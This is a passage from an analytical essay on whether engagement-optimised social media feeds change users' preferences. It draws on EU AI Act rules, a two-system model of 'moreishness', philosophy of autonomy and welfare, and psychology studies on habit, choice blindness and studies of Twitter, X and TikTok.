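The final text is broader than the 2021 draft quoted by Franklin and colleagues, which mentioned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The EU amended the Act again in July 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, while the other bans were already in force. The new bans cover intimate images made without consent and material depicting child sexual abuse, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so they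 have little to do with preference changes.

Users' later approval is irrelevant under these rules. A company that manipulated people into seriously harmful decisions could not defend itself under Article 5 by showing that they were now glad, and a user's regret would not prove a violation. The evening reader would probably have no case, whether she approved or regretted it, because her app shows her videos openly and an hour of them a night is unlikely to count as significant harm. A child who lost sleep and fell behind at school because of a feed might have a stronger case, since the law specifically mentions age.

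The rules in Article 5 concern behaviour and decisions, so a change in what someone wants matters only if it leads her to act differently. The condition about decisions people "would not have otherwise taken" also requires knowing what they would have decided without the influence, which is hard to establish when everyone they know uses the same feed. Lawmakers have reason to reserve outright bans for serious and provable harm, but that leaves most slow changes of taste outside Article 5.

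### An impulsive system and a reflective one

A company can make its users worse off without meaning to. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their model treats a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there.

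The model has four variables:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time on something else, such as reading.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A session has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives the user a net gain of v̄ − W. After that, she gets nothing from the videos, but system 1 keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her W, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives

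expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The user wants ten items, which give her a net gain of 5. The company then tries content that is increasingly moreish but no more valuable to her.

| Moreishness, p | Items watched | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
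| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

At p = 5/6, engagement has risen by half, but her utility has fallen to zero, so watching leaves her no better off than staying away. This is the longest session the company can get, because she quits if it increases moreishness any further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the level that maximises engagement gives the user zero utility.

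At p = 4/5, she is right to open the app because she still gains 1, and she can truthfully say she is glad to have it. But she gained 5 before the company optimized the feed, so she can honestly endorse the app even after losing four fifths of the benefit.

Moreishness isn't always bad, and in another of their examples, more moreish content is also more valuable. If each item's value in the table were 1.5 + 0.4p, the user's utility would rise from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 1/2, so she and the company would both gain up to that point. Her utility would then fall to zero at about p = 0.9, where engagement would be highest. Engagement can also be a poor measure of utility without any impulsiveness, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes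 close to maximising utility.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it observes only how long they stay. Real companies have more information, though *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) notes that signals such as likes and watch time are abundant and easy to predict, which makes them convenient stand-ins for what users value. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, find the same gap in radiology, where an algorithm that automates radiologists' work predicts the diagnoses they make in the moment, although its makers hope to capture their considered judgment.

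To look for the problem, companies could ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare the answer with how long they stay. In the table's fourth row, that would be ten items against fourteen. They could also check whether satisfaction falls after long sessions, or whether sessions get longer while fewer people open the app. Another option is to insert a break, since people whom system 1 was keeping there will tend to leave, while those who still want more will carry on.

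### When the reflective system changes too

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They also assume that users don't change, and they suggest adding habit formation in future work. The evening reader's case violates this assumption, because the app may have changed what she values on reflection.

Suppose p has risen to 4/5, as before, but she now values each item at 2 instead of 1.5. By her new values, her utility is 10 − 4 = 6, up from the 5 she started with. By her old values, it is 1. The model provides no way to tell which figure is right. It can distinguish an impulse from a considered preference, but not whether she was right to acquire a considered preference.

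Her alternatives may also change. Suppose she still values each item at 1.5 but is out of practice at reading, so W has fallen to 0.5. Her utility is now 10 − 2 = 8. The videos give her the same value as before, but the gain looks larger because she gives up less to watch them. A company that measured only how much people preferred its app to their other options could therefore report a larger benefit after making those options worse.

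### Why satisfying preferences is not enough

Researchers commonly describe a recommender as a system that estimates what people prefer and uses the estimate to find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this description contains a moral justification, because it treats satisfying people's preferences as the measure of their welfare. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that most of it relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined.

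The justification works only if choices reveal preferences and satisfying preferences improves welfare. The potato chips example shows how the first condition can fail, since the guest keeps eating chips he would rather not eat. Preference shifts cast doubt on the second, because if satisfaction were all that mattered, a system that made people easy to please would be as good as one that served them well.

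A defender could say that only some preferences matter for welfare, such as those people would keep after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Philosophers take this position seriously, but companies would then have to find out which preferences qualify, and they can't tell that from clicks. Khosrowi and Beck think most recommender research lacks an explicit theory of which preferences are relevant, and they outline a research programme to develop one. Their argument shows that a company can't establish that its recommender makes people better off just by predicting their choices accurately, though it doesn't show that recommenders make people worse off.

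### The charge of paternalism

If the evening reader's own satisfaction doesn't settle how well she is doing, someone else may end up deciding for her. Judging how her want arose carries a similar danger, because autonomy normally protects people from interference, and a theory under which their wants count as inauthentic removes some of that protection. Quante notes that an overly demanding account of autonomy would both encourage paternalism and provide a justification for it.

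Christman tries to avoid this by leaving the judgment to the person. As Stoljar explains, he rejects accounts that require particular external conditions for autonomy because he thinks they lead to perfectionism. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons* says he uses this term for the view that some values are valid whatever the person judges. Some perfectionists would deny that a soldier who embraces a code of unconditional obedience is autonomous, even if he does so after long reflection. Christman's approach allows that the soldier can be autonomous, but it also makes it harder to criticise an institution that taught him to approve of obedience.

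One reply to the charge is that doubts about a single want needn't affect someone's general right to run her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smokers who can't control their smoking but are otherwise autonomous. A second reply is that judging how someone fares is different from interfering with her. A researcher can conclude that the evening reader was better off with novels and still think nobody should take her phone away.

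Rules can also apply to the company instead of its users. For example, a company could turn off autoplay by default or let people add breaks to their feeds, while keeping every video available. Some users would find these measures annoying, so they should be able to reverse them. The company has to choose some design, and choosing the one that keeps people watching longest is no more respectful of their judgment than choosing one that makes it easier to stop.

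### More than pleasure

Anyone who judges a preference change by its results needs a view of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasure matters, so for them the evening reader is better off if she enjoys her evenings more than she used to and loses no pleasure elsewhere. A hedonist can still criticise a feed that has made her want the videos more without making her like them more. But he has no complaint if she has come to enjoy the videos through repeated exposure, even if she now reads much less.

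Many people would find this too narrow. Derek, from the earlier example, wanted to be a poet even though he knew poetry wouldn't make him happy. The evening reader may likewise have thought novels slow and sometimes dull but worth having read. Kanwal and Tran accordingly define well-being to include both objective aspects of flourishing and the satisfaction of subjective preferences. The two-system model doesn't require hedonism either, since v̄ is whatever value the reflective system places on an item.

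The hedonist can reply that a longer list of goods lets researchers bring in their own tastes. Novels have more prestige than short videos, and a researcher who counts reading as good in itself has decided the case before looking at any evidence. This objection is serious, and one way to meet it is to look first at goods the person valued both before and after the change. The evening reader probably wanted to sleep well, see her friends and be able to concentrate before she installed the app, and she probably still does. If the app has damaged her sleep, friendships or concentration, she has reason to object by both her old and new standards, and nobody has to rank novels above videos. If all three are intact and she enjoys her evenings more, it is hard to argue that the change has made her worse off.

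## Whether a habit produces its own endorsement

Both sides of this dispute give some weight to what the evening reader says about her evenings. How much weight it deserves depends partly on whether her judgment is independent of the behaviour she is judging. Suppose she picks up the phone after dinner out of habit, later notices how much she watches, and concludes that she must love it. The habit would then have produced the approval that defenders want to judge it by.

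Psychologists have tested the separate steps in this story, though mostly with coffee, jam and photographs of strangers.

### Explaining a habit

People often give the wrong reason for a habitual act. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) reports an online experiment with 809 adults, and *Wake up and smell the habit* (Miller, 2022) describes the procedure. Participants recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, then pressed a left-hand or right-hand key over and over. They were then asked whether they would help out by doing extra trials, and answered by pressing a key. Those who had practised the key that now meant "no" refused more often than those who had practised both keys equally. They tended to explain their answers by their mood, although the practice had far more influence.

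The other study followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. They said tiredness was about twice as important as habit as a reason for drinking it. Their records of coffee drinking and tiredness, made every two hours for a week, showed that habit had as much influence as tiredness. They still favoured tiredness when the researchers paid them for accurate explanations, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the mismatch. People also overlooked habit when they explained what others did, which suggests they weren't just flattering themselves.

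The key-pressing experiment is stronger than the coffee study because the researchers controlled who practised what. The coffee study compares people's ratings of importance with a statistical association, and the two don't measure quite the same thing. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to the review by Wood, Mazar and Neal, raises a further objection, that the review dismisses goal-directed explanations too easily. If a habitual coffee drinker is still drinking to wake up, "I was tired" may be a good answer. This objection is a weaker defence of the people who cited their mood, because they named the wrong cause even if practice affected them through some goal.

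People can explain an action without endorsing it. Someone may say she drank coffee because she was tired and still not approve of drinking it. *Habits in Dual Process Models*, by Wood, Labrecque and colleagues, describes how people may go from explaining an action to endorsing it. They may reason, "I do this often, so I must like to do it." A familiar action is also easy, and the ease can feel pleasant.

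In one study, people were more certain of their intentions when a habit was strong, even though those intentions didn't predict what they did. In another, researchers flashed words at runners too briefly for them to notice. Runners with strong habits recognised the word "running" faster after the name of a place where they usually ran, but not after a word for one of their goals, such as "relax". Yet they were more convinced than other runners that their goals influenced their running.

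But people don't always talk themselves into liking what they do. Wood and colleagues also describe cinema-goers with a strong habit of eating popcorn, who ate as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, even though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. In a conference room, where nothing triggered the habit, they ate more of the fresh popcorn than the stale. The habit kept them eating in the cinema without changing their opinion of the popcorn. Stale popcorn tastes bad at once, though, and it is harder to notice that an evening was slightly worse than it could have been.

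Inferring that people like what they do repeatedly is often sensible, too. Across 33 studies, people who performed a behaviour more often tended to have more favourable intentions towards it (a correlation of 0.43), probably because most habits begin with something a person wanted to do. The evening reader's coming back is weaker evidence of what she wanted, because a company trained the app to bring her back.

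### Defending a choice they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues, psychologists in Sweden, found a way to separate what people chose from what they believed they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), they showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for six of the pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

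Participants noticed about a fifth of the swaps while handling the photographs, or a third including cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed odd. In most of the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

The participants then chose from all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. They picked the same face as before 93 percent of the time if they had received the face they chose, but only 57 percent of the time after a swap. If they hadn't noticed the swap, this fell to 44 percent, so they picked the face they had originally rejected slightly more than half the time.

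At the end, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. When there had been no swap, they rated the faces they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the ones they had rejected. The swap reduced this gap to 0.2 points, so on average it nearly erased people's preferences but did not reverse them.

People might have come to like the rejected face because they looked at it for longer. To test this, the researchers openly gave another group the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. This group repeated its original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people in the same experiment who were secretly given the rejected face, whether or not they noticed. Looking longer may have had some effect, but believing they had chosen the face had a larger one.

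Choice blindness occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to try their favourite again and explain why they preferred it. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

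Political opinions are closer to the values people use to judge their lives. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people on a Swedish campus how far they agreed with twelve proposals on schools, health care and the environment. The participants then reviewed four of their answers on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. They could change any answer, but they corrected only half of the altered ones.

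Some participants only had to read out the false answers, while others also had to argue for them. When the researchers asked again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and those who had argued for them had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People with better analytical skills caught more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

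Testing endorsement by asking people for reasons may change the endorsement. If an interviewer asks the evening reader why she is glad she took up videos, she will probably give some reasons, and giving them may make her gladder. Christman's revised account requires people to reflect on how they acquired a value, so it would need a safeguard against this effect. An interviewer could ask for reasons on both sides, or record her opinion before asking her to defend it.

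### How blind, and for how long?

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) repeated the face experiment on computers with 32 people in Singapore. Participants mentioned only 17 percent of the swaps as they happened, and 12 of the 32 mentioned at least one. But when the researchers later asked about problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps. When participants were told that the computer had swapped faces for only one group, 26 of the 32 thought they were in it. Some were probably guessing, but people may notice more swaps than they mention without being asked.

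Taya and colleagues also suspected a flaw in the earlier experiments. Participants had always rated the supposedly chosen face first, and they might have given the first face a higher score out of convenience. In Singapore, participants rated the faces later, in random order. The table shows the average difference, in standardised units, between their ratings of the face they originally chose and the one they rejected. It covers the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later.

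| After choosing, the participant | Gap about six minutes later | Gap about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| explained the face they chose | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| explained nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| explained the rejected face, after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Within minutes, explaining a real choice had strengthened the preference and explaining a false one had weakened it, but two weeks later there was no detectable difference. The shift in political opinions lasted at least a week, perhaps because arguments are easier to remember than a stranger's face. The Swedish participants had also restated their opinions a few minutes after the trick, which might have helped the shift last.

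### Liking an option more after choosing it

Psychologists have believed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that people's ratings of two options can move apart after they choose between them, even if their preferences don't change. Suppose a man's settled liking is 7 for one painting and 5 for another, but his ratings vary a little from day to day. On the first day he happens to give both a 6. He then chooses the painting he really likes more, and later rates them 7 and 5. His choice revealed a difference in liking that already existed, but comparing his ratings before and after makes it look as if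 choosing created it.

Chen and Risen tested the idea by having some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. The ratings shifted in the same way, although the choice came later and couldn't have caused the shift. Studies of apps could go wrong in the same way. If people rate two kinds of video equally, choose one, and later rate it higher, the app may have revealed their preference without changing it.

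Researchers can avoid this problem by using a choice that reveals nothing about what people already prefer. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tali Sharot's team told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to read, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen showed only nonsense symbols. When people then saw which destination they had supposedly picked, they rated it higher than before. A follow-up found some of these changes up to three years later. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, the ratings rose only when people believed that they, not a computer, had made the choice.

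Blind choices have also produced weaker evidence. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose objects without knowing what they were, and capuchin monkeys had only the illusion of choosing. They say other shortcomings make its findings hard to interpret. Critics have also questioned whether picking between two options one can't see is a choice.

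The effects are also small. Johansson and colleagues cite an average of 0.26 standard deviations across four studies designed to meet Chen and Risen's objection. Their own face experiment found a larger effect, 0.73, and it also meets the objection because the experimenters chose at random which face people received.

Results on how long the effect lasts are mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early study of books in which the change held steady for half an hour. In a study of jobs, people leaned towards the rejected job after four minutes and the chosen one after fifteen, but the effect was gone after ninety minutes.

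If believing that one chose matters this much, a feed should produce less of this effect than a library. The evening reader knows that the app picks each video and plays it without asking. But she may still believe that she chose videos over novels, and that belief could strengthen her approval of her evenings as a whole, even if it does little to make her approve of any single clip.

### Calling it an addiction

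The evidence so far suggests that people may approve of their habits too readily, but they can also condemn them too quickly. According to *Psychology* (2025), a Nature Asia press release, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. Eighteen percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, and 5 percent agreed substantially. Only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal or trouble controlling their use. So at least eight out of nine people who called themselves addicted did not have those symptoms.

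Anderson and Wood think the news may be partly responsible. In three years of American coverage, they found 4,383 articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". In their experiment with 824 other users, described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), one group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about their use, and the other group only answered the questions. The first group felt less in control and blamed both themselves and Instagram more for their overuse.

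The experiment shows that the label can change how people see their own use, but not that newspapers gave them the label. *Beyond time spent online* (2026) studies how people judge their use in light of news, expert warnings and other people's opinions, and it also doesn't claim that public discussion causes those judgments.

The 2 percent figure is also uncertain. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the main diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction. Her colleague Natalia Martín-María notes that people with drug addictions may take a long time to realise they have a problem, or never realise it, so a questionnaire could miss some cases. But Gunschera et al. (2026) warn that scales based on drug addiction risk treating normal behaviour as an illness. Young people, who use these apps most, may also answer differently from adults in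 their forties.

Calling oneself addicted is also not always a complaint, since people say it fondly about television series and crosswords. Paying for limits on one's own use would be a better sign of disapproval. Still, a few minutes of thinking about addiction were enough to make people feel less in control and assign more blame, and neither response suggests approval.

If Wood is right, coffee drinkers and Instagram users both overlook their habit and mistakenly explain their behaviour by a feeling, perhaps tiredness for coffee and a craving for Instagram. Tiredness is a respectable reason to drink coffee, while a craving for Instagram sounds like a problem. People could therefore approve of one habit and disapprove of another without having thought much about what either does for them.

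This weakens an argument on each side. Defenders of later endorsement cited the many daily users who say they wish they didn't use their feeds, but some of those users may have picked up their regret from other people. The same possibility is a problem for critics who treat regret as what users really think. A company that dropped every feature users called addictive might be responding to headlines more than to anything wrong with the features.

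### From a card trick to a year of evenings

The evening reader's situation differs from these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effects. A participant holds the wrong photograph once, for a few seconds, while the evening reader has had hundreds of evenings to infer from that she must like videos, and she gets another chance to defend them whenever a friend asks about them. If small effects build up with repetition, they could become large over a year. The experiments don't test this, because none repeats the influence for months.

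But nobody has lied to her about what she watched, and she knows far more about her videos than anyone can learn about a stranger's face in four seconds. She finds out every night whether she enjoys them, and if they bored her, she would probably notice, as the popcorn eaters did.

The experiments also measure approval of different things. People who defend the wrong jam are approving of a jam. The political experiment comes closer to a person's values, but it didn't measure whether people approved of how they formed their opinions. The evening reader's approval of wanting videos, or of the app's part in the change, could be easier to influence than a taste for jam because she has less direct experience to check it against. It could also be harder if she has thought about it carefully.

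The evidence gives most reason to doubt a mild, general endorsement, such as "I suppose I like it, I do it every night." It gives less reason to doubt a man who says he loves choral music and also goes to concerts, because he is unlikely to have inferred his love of the music from how often a streaming service played it to him.

A company could test whether habit itself produces approval by randomly turning autoplay off for half of its new users. Over several months, it would ask people in both groups during some sessions how much they were enjoying the videos. At the end, it would ask everyone, away from the app, whether they approved of how they spent their evenings. If the group with autoplay formed stronger habits and approved more, but had enjoyed the videos no more, the extra approval would probably have come from the habit.

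## Whether social media users like and endorse what they want

If habit led the evening reader to approve of her videos, she could approve of them more than she enjoyed them. In surveys of current users, use, wanting, liking and endorsement are only loosely related, so engagement is not a reliable sign that a feed is serving people by their own standards. It would be a reasonable sign if the heaviest users also liked their feeds most and approved of what they saw there. In one experiment, many students who used TikTok would have given up money to have it switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included.

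### Wanting and liking among young adults

The experiments on rats did not show whether feeds increase how much people want them without increasing how much people like them. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, measured wanting and liking in 411 people aged 18 to 30, who estimated that they spent 4.6 hours a day on social media. Participants rated four statements about liking, such as that using social media gives them pleasure, and four about wanting, such as that they feel a strong desire to check social media when they see their phone.

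The wanting and liking scores had a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who wanted social media more tended to like it more, but differences in liking accounted for only about 14 percent of the differences in wanting. Short questionnaires are imprecise, which weakens correlations, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

The table shows how well each score predicted three outcomes, holding the other score constant. A value of 0.39 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on wanting tended to be 0.39 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

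| Outcome | Liking | Wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| How often people checked | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Symptoms of problematic use | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.38 |

Wadsley and Ihssen found that wanting predicted checking and problematic use much better than liking did. But liking predicted time spent slightly better than wanting did, although they had expected heavier use to go with wanting and not with liking. So people who spend hours on social media have generally not stopped enjoying it.

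When companies measure return visits, they may mostly be measuring how often people feel an urge to look, whereas total time reflects enjoyment at least as much as that urge. Neither is a good measure of either feeling, because wanting and liking together explained only 19 percent of the differences in how often people checked and 7 percent of the differences in hours spent. One of the wanting statements mentioned the desire to check, so similar wording may explain part of the link between wanting and checking.

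Participants also looked at the logos of social media apps they used, each with a red notification badge, and rated how much the logo made them want to check the app. The researchers subtracted participants' ratings of two other logos, such as the one for their phone's app store. People who reacted more strongly to the social media logos scored higher on wanting (a correlation of 0.21), but not detectably higher on liking (0.07). This is consistent with cues triggering wanting separately from pleasure, though both measures relied on people's own reports of their urges.

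In a reaction-time test, which did not rely on such reports, participants pressed one key to move towards a logo on the screen and another to move away. They took 666 milliseconds on average to approach a social media logo and 784 to approach the logo of an app such as Maps or Weather. They were also slightly slower to move away from social media logos than from the others. People who approached the social media logos faster checked social media a little more often, but they did not spend more time on it or have more symptoms of problematic use. The tendency to approach these logos faster seems to be common among young adults, including those whose use causes them no trouble.

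None of this measures endorsement directly. The closest measure was a survey question about whether participants used social media too much, and 61 percent said they did. Thirty percent believed they were addicted, although only 6 percent reached the questionnaire's threshold for addiction. As with the Instagram users who called themselves addicted, people may have borrowed this judgment from others. People can also think they use something too much and still like it and want to keep it.

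### Activities people say they overdo

*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) compared ten behaviours, including social media use, gambling, shopping and work, with the use of alcohol, nicotine, cannabis and other drugs. The 749 adult participants were recruited through social media and a Hungarian news site. They imagined themselves in a situation such as sitting in front of their favourite drink. They then rated liking by estimating how good they would feel before, during and after having it, and wanting by estimating how much willpower they would need to resist or stop.

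Willpower is a sensible measure of wanting, because asking people directly what they want can produce misleading answers. A recovering drinker at a party may say he doesn't want a drink and still struggle to refuse one.

People who did an activity more intensely expected to need more willpower at all three points. They also expected to feel slightly worse before and during the activity, though intensity explained very little of the variation in feeling. Wanting followed a similar pattern for substances and behaviours. These results fit Robinson and Berridge's theory better than Wadsley and Ihssen's results do, because wanting rose with use and liking did not.

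But File and colleagues asked about wanting and liking only for activities that participants said they had overdone in the past year. Someone who spends four hours a day on Instagram and loves it may not think she overdoes it, in which case she would not have been asked how much she liked it. Leaving out contented heavy users would make liking seem less connected to use than it is. The main comparison also pooled all the behaviours, so it can't show whether social media follows the same pattern as gambling or overwork.

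Both studies asked people to sum up or imagine their feelings. Someone who says social media gives her pleasure may be remembering the best ten minutes of a two-hour session. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to rate their feelings at random moments while they scroll.

### Posts that people want to see

Users may also like social media in general without approving of what a feed selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted to see. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed.

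Participants then saw all these posts in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it when they used Twitter. Milli and colleagues (2023) give the percentages in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper:

| Posts | Feed | Wanted | Indifferent | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Chronological | 62.6 | 24.0 | 13.4 |
| All | Ranked for engagement | 64.8 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
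| Political only | Chronological | 59.8 | 24.0 | 16.2 |
| Political only | Ranked for engagement | 55.7 | 22.4 | 22.0 |

Overall, people valued posts in the ranked feed slightly more than posts in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the ranked feed's political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The algorithm therefore increased use while barely improving how much people valued what they saw.

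Participants also judged that 62 percent of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Across all posts, the ranked feed made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, and it worsened their opinion of their political opponents. The researchers had predicted that it would make people happier and less upset, reasoning that people return to a site that makes them feel good.

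Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, in which case their clicks would be a better guide to what they want than their answers. This could explain some of the gap, but participants also reported that the posts made them angry, which makes it less likely that they enjoyed them. Participants also wanted most of the posts in both feeds, so the study doesn't support the idea that an engagement-ranked feed consists mainly of things people would rather not see.

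Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts that person valued most out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it removed posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. People approved of the posts in the third feed, but a feed built on their approval could leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

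Approval and engagement don't always conflict. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts to help rank content can make users more likely to stay.

### Posts that match people's values

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked at values instead of individual posts. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and recorded which of nineteen basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, mattered most to each user. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers then calculated which values made a post more likely to appear in the user's For You feed.

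People followed accounts that broadly matched their values (average correlation 0.30). Among those accounts' posts, the algorithm promoted values that correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, they again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a slight match for Republicans (0.04). The finding that the algorithm promotes values contrary to users' own is therefore fairly secure for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

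Replies may help to explain the difference. Posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values. Posts that they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values on average. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking formula could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replies to a post because it appals her may therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues present this as a theory that still needs a causal test, and their data on engagement came from only 149 people.

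Participants also believed that the feed matched their values better than it did. Someone might endorse her feed partly because of this mistake, and a survey that measured only satisfaction would not reveal it.

A mismatch between a user's feed and her values is weaker evidence than a rejected post, though. A woman who cares most about protecting nature may be happy to see cricket in her feed. The evening reader's baking videos probably have little to do with her deepest values, and she doesn't expect them to.

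### Paying to switch TikTok off

In the studies of X, people disapproved of some of what a feed showed them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students whether they would rather have a whole platform disappear for a while. They used money to measure the answers, because people are more likely to mean a preference they pay for.

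The researchers first asked students who used TikTok how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A computer drew the actual offer at random, so students gained nothing by naming an inflated price. The researchers then asked how much students would want if all the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, students chose between leaving things as they were and deactivating TikTok for all participating students, including themselves. They could ask for money to accept the deactivation or give up money to get it. The researchers said they would pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so nobody had to feel guilty about taking TikTok away from a friend.

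*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $39 to leave when others were leaving too. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average payment to $43.

These answers are consistent, because they compare TikTok with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be a student's benefit from using TikTok when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) her benefit from staying off it. The two values are:

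value of her own access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of TikTok's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

A student is in what the researchers call a product market trap if they would have to be paid to be off TikTok while others use it, but would themselves pay for nobody to use it. On the published averages, students would need $55 in the first case and would pay $24 in the second, so being off TikTok while others use it is $79 worse than being off it when nobody does.

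In a late draft, Bursztyn and colleagues (2024) describe a similar but weaker pattern for Instagram. Users wanted $47 to leave Instagram on their own but would have paid $6 to have it switched off for everyone. Users of both platforms were divided, with 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users willing to pay to have their platform switched off for everyone.

The students who took part were not typical. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among the Instagram users, 39 percent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The trap is therefore probably less common among students in general than in the experiment, but not rare.

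Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Users placed a positive value on these apps even when the alternative was that nobody had them, so dislike of technology can't explain the whole result.

### Being left out

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without a platform why they still used it. According to a chart in their policy brief, 76 percent of these Instagram users mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. Among the TikTok users, 40 percent mentioned a fear of missing out, 33 percent addiction and 31 percent entertainment.

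*The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* (Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen, 2021) reports a second analysis of the 411 young adults whose wanting and liking Wadsley and Ihssen measured. People who often checked social media tended to be motivated by social rewards, including the wish to avoid missing out, and by the hope of finding enjoyable content. An apparently bare urge to check may therefore sometimes be a worry about what friends are doing.

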